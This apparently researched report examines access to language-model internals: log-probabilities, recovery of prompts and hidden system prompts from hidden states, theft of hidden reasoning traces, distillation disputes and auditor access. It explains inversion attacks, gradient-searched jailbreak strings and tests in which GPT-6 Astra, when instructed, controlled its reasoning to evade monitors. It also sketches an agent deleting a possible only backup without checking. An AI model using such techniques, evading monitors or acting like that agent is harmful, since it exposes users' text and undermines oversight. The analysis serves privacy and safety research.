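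Without log-probabilities, a developer can estimate an answer's probability by asking the same question many times and counting how often that answer appears. If the true probability is 0.9, a hundred runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.03, but they cost a hundred times as much as one run.

Log-probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to answer B in 70% of runs and to C in the other 30%. Once the reasoning has reached one of these answers, the model may write that letter with a probability of 0.99. The log-probability then reflects how firmly the answer follows from the reasoning in that run, but doesn't show that another run might have ended differently. Here, counting how often each answer appears across runs gives a better measure of confidence.

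### Who still returns them

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, customers can request log-probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none", so that the model answers without reasoning first. In November 2026, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra had this setting. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol did not, so they returned no log-probabilities. The older GPT-5.6 models also allow "none", according to OpenAI's guide.

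Models have not always returned log-probabilities, even where the rules permit them. Customers who tested GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off usually got the log-probability of the chosen token, but several of these models returned a server error when asked for two or more alternatives. The developer with the classification labels got an empty list from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 whenever the request required a fixed answer format, as many programs do when requesting labels.

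The evidence on Google is older. Zhang and colleagues obtained log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0, so Google's service returned them for that model. In the forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, someone had replied by December 2025 that Gemini did not yet support log-probabilities through the interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. In another thread, *We need a logit_bias parameter*, someone promised to forward a request for a logit bias to Google's product team.

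In October 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to log-probabilities, and only for a handful of models and through workarounds. That would mean Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek gave no access, but the paper doesn't name them, and the results for Gemini 2.0 suggest that the claim may be too broad. The four companies may also have changed what they offer by late 2026. This uncertainty matters less for Mistral and DeepSeek, because both have published the weights of many models, and anyone who runs one of those models can read every logit.

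## Hidden states that give away the text

Hidden states can expose what people typed into a model. In split inference, for example, a phone runs the model's first layers and sends only the hidden states to a server, so the text never leaves the phone. This protects the user's text only if the server can't reconstruct it from the hidden states.

### Why two prompts almost never share a state

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Squaring is not injective, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Several steps inside a transformer also map different numbers to the same result, so researchers often assumed that a model discards part of its input. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states at their last token.

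The proof treats the prompts as fixed and the model's parameters as the variable. Suppose a model had a single parameter θ, and its hidden state was θ² for one prompt and θ + 2 for another. The states are equal only if θ is −1 or 2, and a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly −1 or 2. For a real model with many parameters, the argument has five steps:

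1. For two prompts s and s′, let D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖², where r is the hidden state at the last token. The prompts collide if D(θ) = 0.
2. D is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
3. D is not zero everywhere, because someone could choose parameters by hand that separate the prompts. For instance, one attention head could put nearly all its weight on the first token that differs.
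4. Developers start training from random parameters, which have zero probability of falling in a set without volume.
5. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. The probability of a collision is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps.

The second step requires smooth functions inside the feed-forward blocks. This excludes the older function max(0, x), which is zero for every negative x, but all 18 models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use functions that meet the requirement. The theorem also assumes ordinary gradient descent with step sizes below 1, while developers usually train large models with variants such as Adam. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so two states could still be too close for a computer to tell apart.

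Tests on finished models address the last two points. The researchers compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of six models and found no collisions. They counted two states as colliding if they were within about 0.000001 of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added each token in the vocabulary to each prompt in turn, and compared the resulting states. None of the more than 343 billion pairs per model collided.

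Another test used 10,000 different Wikipedia passages, each followed by "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is always "dog", but the states at "lazy" were all different. A hidden state therefore retains traces of earlier text that the model doesn't need to predict the next word.

### Recovering a text one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote a program, SIPIT, that reconstructs the text from the hidden states at every position of one layer and the model's weights up to that layer. Because the model processes text from left to right, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t. Someone who already knows the first t − 1 tokens can run the model with each candidate for the next token and see which one produces the observed state.

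Suppose the vocabulary consists of "no", "pain" and "fever", and an attacker has two hidden states, (0.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.4).

| Position | Text tried | State the model computes | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | (0.2, 0.9) | Yes |
| 1 | pain | (0.7, 0.1) | No |
| 1 | fever | (0.5, 0.6) | No |
| 2 | no no | (0.3, 1.0) | No |
| 2 | no pain | (1.1, 0.4) | Yes |
| 2 | no fever | (0.9, 0.7) | No |

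The text is "no pain", and the attacker needed at most six trials to find it. Testing whole two-word texts would have taken up to nine. The difference is much larger for ten tokens from Mistral 7B's vocabulary of 32,000. SIPIT needs at most 320,000 trials, while testing whole texts could take about 10⁴⁵.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer trials because it uses gradients to choose the order in which it tries the candidates. It starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token's embedding, adjusts this vector to bring the resulting state closer to the observed one, and tries the tokens whose embeddings are nearest to the adjusted vector. With Mistral 7B, it tested about 60 candidates per position on average.

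The method recovered every token in all reported tests. For 100 prompts of 20 tokens each on GPT-2 Small, it took an average of 28 seconds per prompt on one GPU, compared with more than an hour when it tried candidates in random order. Ten-token prompts took about two minutes with Mistral 7B and nine with Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary four times as large. Using a deeper layer added little time. These texts are short, but the work grows less than exponentially with their length.

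Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. Their program adjusts the vector for up to a fixed number of steps and only then looks for a matching token among its nearest neighbours. With up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 neighbours, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 neighbours, it recovered 97.5%, taking 27.5 seconds per token. On a common set of 100 prompts, SIPIT was about 47 times faster than this more accurate setting and made no errors. Recovery depends heavily on the search method, so a low recovery rate from one program is weak evidence that the states are safe.

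The errors were mostly in common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close to many others. These tokens also appear most often, so the error counts probably exaggerate how much harder they are to recover. Even so, Słowikowski and Majewski found that names, technical terms and digits were recovered more accurately, and they suspect that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary prose. The attacker can also detect a wrong reconstruction, because the recovered text doesn't reproduce the hidden states.

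### With less than every state and all the weights

The method has less information to use if the attacker has only one hidden state, such as the one a TalkTuner probe reads. By the theorem, the last state identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues have left it to future work to find an efficient way to recover the prompt from that state. An attacker who suspects that a message came from a particular list can still check by running every entry through the model and comparing the resulting states with the one they have.

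Finite precision limits the theorem too. At 16 bits per number, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits, while a token from Llama 3's vocabulary takes about 17. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, so some prompts must share a state. This gives little protection to someone who releases a state for every position, because an attacker can then work through the prompt in order, using each state to identify only one more token.

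Many operators also quantise their models, storing the weights in fewer bits. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when they reduced the weights to four bits, and SIPIT still recovered all 50 test prompts for each of two models. They didn't test coarser rounding of the released hidden states.

An attacker without the weights can learn from examples how to recover text from hidden states. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden states as a foreign language and trains a translation model on pairs of states and texts. For inputs of about 1,000 tokens, this reached a token F1 score of 81.6 out of 100. The attacker needs hidden states for her own texts, which a service would supply if it returned hidden states to every customer.

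With access to the model's weights, the same group recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation from the hidden states in a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, with an F1 score of 86.88. One attacker they consider is an outside safety auditor who is allowed to read the states and secretly keeps a copy.

### Prompts from probabilities

Probabilities can reveal a prompt too. In *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities a language model gives to every possible first token of its answer. They trained it on a collection of 2.33 million prompts. For new prompts from the same collection, it recovered 27% exactly using probabilities from Llama 2 7B and 23% using those from the chat version.

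SIPIT checks each token against a hidden state, whereas the inverter guesses the text from a single list of probabilities. The inverter does not need the model's weights, but its answer is not guaranteed to be correct. In one case it turned a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* into one about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, keeping the form of the question but getting the details wrong. It also did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of prompt, recovering only 6.6% of one set of human-written requests to the chat model.

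In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) used the fact that complete log-probabilities reveal the last hidden state in different coordinates. This let them shorten each list of log-probabilities enough for an inverter to take the lists for 64 successive tokens as input, and exact recovery of prompts from Llama 2 Chat rose from 23% to 51%. Later tokens help because a model often repeats or paraphrases its prompt as it answers. Hidden system prompts, the instructions a provider or developer adds before the user's text, were much harder to recover, with token F1 scores of 34 to 38 on two collections, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts.

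A provider can make this harder by returning fewer probabilities. Morris and colleagues found that recovery was poor until the inverter had almost the entire list, so the top 20 alone are of little use. Removing the logit bias prevents attackers from assembling the rest. Morris and colleagues call returning only text at temperature 0 the one foolproof protection, but this would also remove confidence scores and varied answers. "Foolproof" also seems too strong if answers repeat parts of the prompt. In the comparison by Nazir and colleagues, an inverter that read only text exactly recovered 21% of the prompts to Llama 2 Chat. *PTP* (2026) pursues the same goal with a model trained to predict the previous token instead of the next one.

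Text that seems unrelated to a prompt can still reveal its gist. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026), a model with a secret instruction to love a certain animal wrote 10,000 sequences of numbers. The researchers then used the model's weights to search for a prompt that would make those sequences likely. The resulting prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, but the search did not recover the instruction's exact words.

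### What noise costs

Adding random noise to hidden states before releasing them is the obvious defence, but it doesn't necessarily protect the text. SIPIT is guaranteed to recover the text as long as the noise vector is shorter than half the distance between the two closest candidates. At the second position in the example above, "no pain" and "no fever" are 0.36 apart, so noise of length 0.17 would not prevent recovery. Longer noise may not be enough either, because in a state with thousands of numbers, most random noise points in directions that don't separate the right token from the other candidates. An attacker who picks the nearest candidate can therefore still succeed with a lot of noise.

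Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, tested 1,536 ways of adding noise to a single hidden state against attackers who had to pick the right prompt from a list. None gave both moderate privacy and moderate usefulness. One kind of noise lowered the attacker's success on Mistral 7B to 7%, compared with 93–95% for other kinds that did similar damage to the model's predictions. But this noise lay in a limited set of directions, and an attacker who knew them could discount them and picked the right prompt every time. Another kind held every attacker to 0.1% or less, but it also failed to combine moderate privacy with moderate usefulness.

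Bell measures usefulness by how well the model can predict the next token from the noisy state. Noise might harm a particular probe less, since a researcher who only wants to know whether a text is formal or casual could manage with noisier states. Bell's solution is a new type of transformer that reaches a middle ground between hiding the text and keeping the states useful, but predicts text somewhat less well. Because it has to be trained from scratch, it can't protect existing models.

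Other tests of noise give mixed results. Dong and colleagues tried quantisation, random omissions and two forms of noise, but could not stop their translation attack without greatly harming the model's output. *SpliTEE* (2026), a system for split inference, adds enough noise that only 12.72% of the tokens in an attacker's reconstruction were correct, and unrelated prompts can have that many tokens in common by chance. Asking GPT-5.4 to repair the reconstruction didn't recover substantially more. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (2026) proposes training small additions to the first layers to hide the prompt while preserving the model's predictions.

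A provider can avoid much of this trade-off by running the probe itself and returning only a percentage. It would still have to limit how many probes a customer may choose, because a customer with 4,096 independent and exact probe scores could calculate all 4,096 numbers in a hidden state.

### Whose text the states contain

For a dashboard like TalkTuner, the danger is small as long as the states cover only the user's own conversation. She already knows what she typed, so she can learn little new about the text from the states, although she may learn something about the model.

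If a provider uses a hidden system prompt and returns states for all positions, anyone with the weights can reconstruct the prompt. Returning states only for the user's own tokens stops SIPIT, which needs the text before each position. But those states still depend on the system prompt through attention, so someone who guesses its wording can run the model on that guess and check whether the states match. The provider could compute the displayed states in a separate run without the system prompt, but then the user would see different states from the ones that produced her answer.

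Hidden states from other people's text are even more sensitive. A researcher who publishes hidden states so that others can repeat her analysis may also be publishing the text. That is harmless for the Bank of England's sentences about US counties. But removing the text and keeping the states would not anonymize conversations with patients, or logs on a shared research server.

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that these states should fall under the same data-protection duties as the text. They contrast this with the 2024 opinion of Hamburg's data protection commissioner that a model's parameters are not personal data. That opinion concerned traces of training data in the weights, and the researchers point out that it doesn't address the states a model computes from a user's message. Under their rule, a provider that deletes a conversation at the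 user's request would also have to delete every hidden state it had saved from that conversation.

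## Reasoning that providers keep hidden

Ordinary users understand reasoning traces more easily than other intermediate results because the traces are already text. Getting readable text out of a hidden state takes a program such as SIPIT. A reasoning trace is technically output rather than an internal value, but the model uses it when writing the answer, and the provider decides whether anyone else sees it.

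Suppose a programmer asks why a monthly report is missing its last day, and the model answers that a loop stops one day early. The reasoning trace might show that the model first considered a time zone error, tested that idea on two dates, rejected it and only then checked the loop. This helps the programmer judge how carefully the model searched, but a rival provider could also use the trace to train another model to search for bugs.

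### From o1 to encrypted blocks

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and withheld the raw trace. Its announcement cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. OpenAI wanted to be able to search traces for signs of manipulation, for example, and argued that this works only if nobody trains the model to make its reasoning presentable. Without that training, the traces may contain things a company doesn't want its customers to read.

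DeepSeek, a Chinese company, instead released R1's weights in January 2025 and let users read its reasoning traces. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, DeepSeek was accused by OpenAI of stealing OpenAI's hidden traces. Google at first showed Gemini's reasoning, which researchers used in prominent early work, but soon hid it, probably for fear of distillation.

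By 2026, commercial services typically showed customers only the answer and a short summary of the reasoning, according to *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). The leading providers also send the customer's software the reasoning trace itself, encrypted so that the customer can't read it. The software returns this encrypted block with the next request, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning without the provider storing it.

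### Passwords in unreadable blocks

*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning traces from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The researchers exploited a weakness in how the services handled encrypted blocks, without breaking the encryption itself. Eight researchers from seven institutions wrote the paper, according to The Stack's *Stolen valor*.

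Developers often publish logs of their sessions with a model, including the blocks. According to the abstract quoted in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), the researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from public repositories and found 367 items of personal data and 182 credentials. That is only about one item for every 574 blocks, but a single working password can be enough to break into an account. Hiding the traces made these developers less safe because it kept them from seeing passwords they could have deleted from the logs.

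The paper also supports the case for hiding traces. Some traces contained dangerous information even though the model had refused the request in its visible answer. Anyone who reuses a published log also cannot check whether someone planted instructions in a block.

The researchers told the providers about their attacks before publishing and could not repeat them afterwards, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. But TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accusa Moonshot AI* describes a follow-up study, dated 30 September, in which the same researchers could still recover traces from GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol through third-party services. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* reports another flaw, which the security company Xint found in August and OpenAI fixed on 23 October.

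### The accusations against Moonshot

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI published its own account of an attack, *Disrupting a coordinated model distillation campaign*. The activity began on 1 July, and on 24 and 25 July more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern. OpenAI linked similar prompts to over 15,000 users and reported that it had stopped them all by 28 July. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI described the attempts as "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate.

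Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, summarises this as an allegation against Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models. OpenAI's wording was narrower. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributed a core cluster of the activity to individuals associated with Moonshot and did not know whether all the operators belonged to the same group.

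Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, but this was before OpenAI's accusation and concerned only one model, so it doesn't directly answer the claim about extraction attempts. Researchers also pointed out at the time that the US government had presented no evidence against Kimi K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

TecnoAndroid describes a study in which Kimi K3 was given 1% of a recovered reasoning trace from Claude Opus 4.8, after which Kimi's reasoning and answer both became more like Claude's in style. Some passages of Claude's and GPT's reasoning were up to about a million times easier to extract from Kimi K3 than from the next model in the comparison. These results suggest that Kimi's training data included text much like those traces. They don't show who collected the text or how much of Kimi's ability came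 from it.

In February 2026, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes Moonshot as later trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. But MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and targeted programming and tool use, so much of what distillers want may be in the visible output.

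The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* points out that distillation is a common technique and not illegal in itself. The companies object to large-scale copying without permission, often from fraudulent accounts. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

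### How much a trace adds to a copy

Anthropic calls transcripts of Claude's reasoning the most valuable kind of data for distillation, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers copying from reasoning traces one of the most urgent forms of distillation. OpenAI tested how much the traces add to distillation and published the results on 20 November 2026.

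OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a study in which a teacher model produced training data on programming and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI trained two copies of a student model on it. One copy learned from what users normally see: final answers, reasoning summaries and the teacher's interactions with tools. The other also learned from the teacher's exact reasoning traces. OpenAI then compared the two students' cyber abilities.

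After the first round of training, the student with the exact traces usually did better. Both students then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training makes its successful attempts more likely. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that afterwards the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest amount of computation tested, and the other student did better with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* mentions only the half of this result that favours hiding the traces.

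OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can limit the transfer of cyberattack capabilities. This is reasonable, but only up to a point, because a serious attacker would probably pay for the extra computation. OpenAI also ran the study itself, and it has an interest in the result because it sells access to models with hidden reasoning. The lower-computation result also suggests that a student model can make up much of the difference through practice.

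Independent researchers are more sceptical. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of a defence stop too early, right after the student has learned from the teacher's outputs. When they continued with reinforcement learning, data that is easy to get from current services improved a student's reasoning as much as full hidden traces did. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* reports a similar result with synthetic traces generated from what services do show. Students trained on these traces improved substantially in mathematics, science and programming, and did better than students trained on the answers and summaries alone.

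Hiding traces thus seems to make copying slower and more expensive without preventing it. That may still help a company that is only months ahead of its rivals. It does less to address the safety concern that a copied model can have dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, because one successful copy is enough to cause that harm.

### What the defences cost customers

OpenAI reports that in its internal tests, automated attackers recovered the reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and its original safeguards, but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. At these rates, 16,000 attempts to recover reasoning from earlier requests would have yielded about 8,640 traces from GPT-6 Astra and 32 from GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic describes distillers as wanting millions of responses,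 so 32 would be of little use to them. An attacker with a method OpenAI hadn't thought of could succeed more often than these tests suggest.

On 12 October, Anthropic reported that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less reasoning data from Claude (The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* notes that the figure comes from Anthropic's own measurements, not an independent audit. The figure also covers only Anthropic's platform, so the distillers may have moved to other providers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a method that escaped its filters would make the reduction look larger than it was.

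Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but a business that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could still lose nearly 100 of them. The filters probably make this mistake most often with people who ask a model to explain its reasoning, because their requests look most like extraction. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the customer gets no answer, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

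Software can also stop working. Anthropic warns on its help pages that programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation may need changes, for example if they shorten a long history or switch tools midway. Anthropic has also turned away what it describes as trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

### What users lose

Customers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. In the Bank of England experiments, the reasoning model typically generated over 200 times as many tokens per question as the ordinary one. On a service that hides its traces, almost the whole bill for such a question would be for text customers never see, and they would have to trust the provider's count. The August paper offers some reassurance, because the length of the traces it recovered closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the services had generated.

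Users lose more from hidden reasoning when a model acts on their behalf. Suppose an agent, a program in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task, deletes a folder. The log records the command but doesn't show whether the agent misread an instruction, misidentified the folder as temporary files, or identified the risk and went ahead. Each cause needs a different fix. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI values reasoning traces for this purpose and describes them as potentially a richer signal than actions and final outputs alone. A provider that hides the traces keeps that signal for itself, so the customer who lost the folder can't use it.

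The trace would help her only as far as it reflects what the model computed. The model can use information it never writes down, as when Claude's middle layers yielded "halfway" during a plain count to five. A trace also reads like a person thinking aloud, so people may believe it more readily than a list of numbers, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg warned about this kind of plausibility.

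In OpenAI's recent tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled what appeared in its reasoning trace better than its predecessor did, and OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT 6 Astra* concludes that such models could evade the programs that monitor their reasoning. These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does this unprompted. OpenAI found no sign of coded messages inside innocent-looking text. It infers that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which makes sense if a model has to write down the steps of a harder task to solve it.

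This makes a trace better evidence of what the agent considered than of what it didn't. A remark in the trace that the folder might hold the only backup would give someone investigating the deleted folder a good lead, but the agent may have represented that risk in its hidden states even if the trace never mentions it.

With an open-weight model, she could also remove a step from the trace, regenerate the rest and see whether the agent still deletes the folder. The new defences make such experiments harder on closed services. According to OKDIARIO, GPT-6.2 discards its earlier reasoning if someone rewrites a message that came before that reasoning.

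### Summaries as a compromise

A summary is enough to show that a model misunderstood a question or relied on the wrong document, and it is quicker to read than several pages of reasoning. Its main weakness comes from its purpose of withholding useful training data. Xint explains that raw reasoning makes richer training data because it includes abandoned approaches and corrections, but people also need those passages to find the cause of an error. For example, if an agent's trace reads "This may be the only backup, but checking would take too long", the summary "I removed a folder to free up space" is true but omits that the folder may have been the only backup and that the agent chose not to check.

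Users can't detect such omissions because they have no trace to compare with the summary. Faithfulness then depends not only on whether the trace matches the computation, but also on whether the summary matches the trace.

More detailed summaries would serve users better, but would also help anyone trying to distil the model. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence against distillation is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct even an approximate reasoning trace. On this evidence, today's summaries may reveal enough for a determined rival to distil the model and still give users too little information about what an agent did.

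Limiting how many traces each customer can see might be a better compromise than shortening all of them, because a distiller needs a great many traces and someone investigating a deleted folder needs only one. Javaheri and colleagues also consider defences that work on batches of data more promising. But the users in the July campaign sent only about four requests each on those two days, so a limit per account would hardly have slowed them down, and the provider would have to know who its customers are for the limit to work.

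## Access for auditors and researchers instead of everyone

A provider can check the identities of a small group of auditors and researchers and bind them by contract, but it can't easily check who all its customers are. Several proposals would therefore open a model's internals only to vetted auditors and researchers. Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits depend on such access, because outside auditors of leading commercial models had mostly been able only to send prompts and read answers. By contrast, while lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs.

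### What an auditor can do with the internals

Access to internals helps most clearly in the search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether adding 20 tokens after a dangerous request can get a model to comply. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 640,000 ways to change just one of the 20, and without gradients she has to try them one by one. A single backward pass through the model gives her gradients, which she can use to estimate how much each change would raise the probability of the forbidden answer. She tests the most promising changes, keeps the best and repeats. The resulting strings often look like gibberish, so human testers are unlikely to think of them.

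Auditors who lack access to a model's gradients can partly work around this by using another model's. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using an open model's gradients to find a string, then sending that string to the closed model. Anyone can do this without special access. But if the string fails, the auditor learns little, because she optimised it for a different model.

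An auditor can also attack the hidden states directly. Unlike words, hidden states can be changed by tiny amounts, so a program can search for the smallest change that causes a failure. A model that withstands large changes offers more assurance than one that has only withstood a list of prompts. However, most of the evidence that this robustness carries over to ordinary inputs comes from image models. Failures found this way are also harder to interpret, because there may be no text that produces the altered state.

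Fine-tuning reveals abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues cite several experiments in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safeguards. An auditor who fine-tunes a model this way learns what it could do for someone who stole its weights, or for a customer with access to fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues' example for probes is less convincing. An auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users who reveal that they are conservative or liberal. They argue that if no classifier could tell the two groups apart from the hidden states, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of harmless answers. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states, so a powerful enough classifier could always tell the groups apart. A simple probe may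 fail only because the information is stored in a more complex form, and it may succeed even if the model doesn't use the information. The auditor would do better to change the presumed political leaning in the hidden states, as TalkTuner does with gender, and see whether the answers change. That test requires even deeper access, so the example still supports Casper and colleagues' conclusion.

### Keeping the weights on the developer's servers

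Developers worry that auditors could leak the model. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. The technical safeguard is an interface that lets auditors run their analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers. NDIF provides a similar interface for open models.

Such an interface also has to limit what it returns. If an auditor receives both the inputs and the outputs of one of the model's matrices, she can calculate the matrix:

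Z = W H, so W = Z H⁻¹

Carlini and colleagues recovered OpenAI's output matrix only up to an unknown change of coordinates because they couldn't see the hidden states. An auditor who sees both the hidden states and the matching logits can calculate the matrix itself, apart from rounding errors. For a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, the values for about 4,096 tokens would be enough, provided the hidden states are linearly independent. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction and add that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do little harm. A ban on sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having someone adjudicate the dispute.

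Auditors often don't need to see the raw values. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) points out that an auditor can train a probe without seeing the hidden states it reads. They can also switch off part of a model and observe the effect without knowing the values they removed. Alternatively, the developer can give auditors a mock model and mock data for developing their tests, then run those tests on the real model and data.

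Auditors could visit the developer and use a secure room for work that they can't do through an interface. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities. The legal safeguards come from financial auditing and include confidentiality agreements, fixed terms of engagement and rules against conflicts of interest.

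Casper and colleagues believe these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to roughly the level that a developer's own employees pose. Employees may even be a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. Their estimate is plausible for trade secrets, but an auditor who copied hidden states could still reconstruct customers' text from them. Auditors can avoid this danger by writing their own prompts, although they then learn less about how people use the model.

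### Which research needs which access

Bucknall and Trager wanted to find the minimum access that different kinds of safety research require. They classified 66 papers and interviewed 12 researchers.

| Research area | Papers | Used only a commercial interface | Access that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models follow users' wishes | 19 | 0 | Fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, details of training |
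| Evaluating abilities and safety | 15 | 5 | Many sampled answers, preferably also fine-tuning |
| Explaining how models work | 25 | 0 | Reading and changing weights and activations |
| Resisting attacks and unusual inputs | 7 | 1 | Fine-tuning, gradients, output probabilities |

In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 32 papers, nearly half, studied models that the researchers' own organisations had built. Bucknall and Trager started from the publications of five AI organisations and added papers that cited those publications, so insiders are probably overrepresented. Even so, none of the 25 papers on how models work relied on a commercial interface alone.

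Seven interviewees, all based mainly at universities, said that access often decided which projects they pursued. Eight complained that providers disclosed too little about their models. In one case from the literature, a researcher attributed a model's behaviour to a training method involving human feedback, and learned after publication that the developer hadn't used this method. A sentence from the provider about how it trained the model would have prevented this mistake, whereas access to hidden states would not.

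Bucknall and Trager recommend a separate research interface that offers logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models and more information about each model. Their core features do not include access to hidden states. Their interviewees agreed that methods for interpreting internals were at an early stage, and one was fairly sure that none could yet support confident claims about safety. Another said in 2023 that this work could not yet be done through an interface but might be later. NDIF has since shown that much of it can be done this way, although only with models whose weights are public.

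Providers would give the most sensitive access only to the researchers they trusted most, perhaps after a board independent of the company's research reviewed each project. Bucknall and Trager admit that it is hard to set fair criteria for trust and to decide what counts as research. Confidentiality could also stop researchers from publishing results that depend on what they saw, which would prevent others from checking those results.

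### The case for requiring only queries

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that regulators should guarantee auditors black-box access and add more only where a particular audit requires it. Training data and procedures provide only suggestive evidence, because the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. The finished model's answers are evidence about the system people will use. Queries also expose fewer secrets, let auditors test how the model responds to situations that haven't arisen yet, and work the same way on every system.

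The paper treats an audit as a statistical test. A system f complies if g(f) ≤ 0, where g measures by how much it exceeds a limit. For hiring software that may select men and women at rates at most η apart,

g(f) = |selection rate for men − selection rate for women| − η

Suppose the limit η on the gap between selection rates is 0.05, and the software selects 150 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women. The gap is 0.075, which exceeds the limit by 0.025, but the standard error is 0.033. An auditor can't reject either the presumption that the software complies or the presumption that it doesn't, so the software passes under the first and fails under the second. With 10,000 invented applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the standard error falls to 0.0067, and the software fails under both. An auditor who can send unlimited queries can run this larger test without access to the weights.

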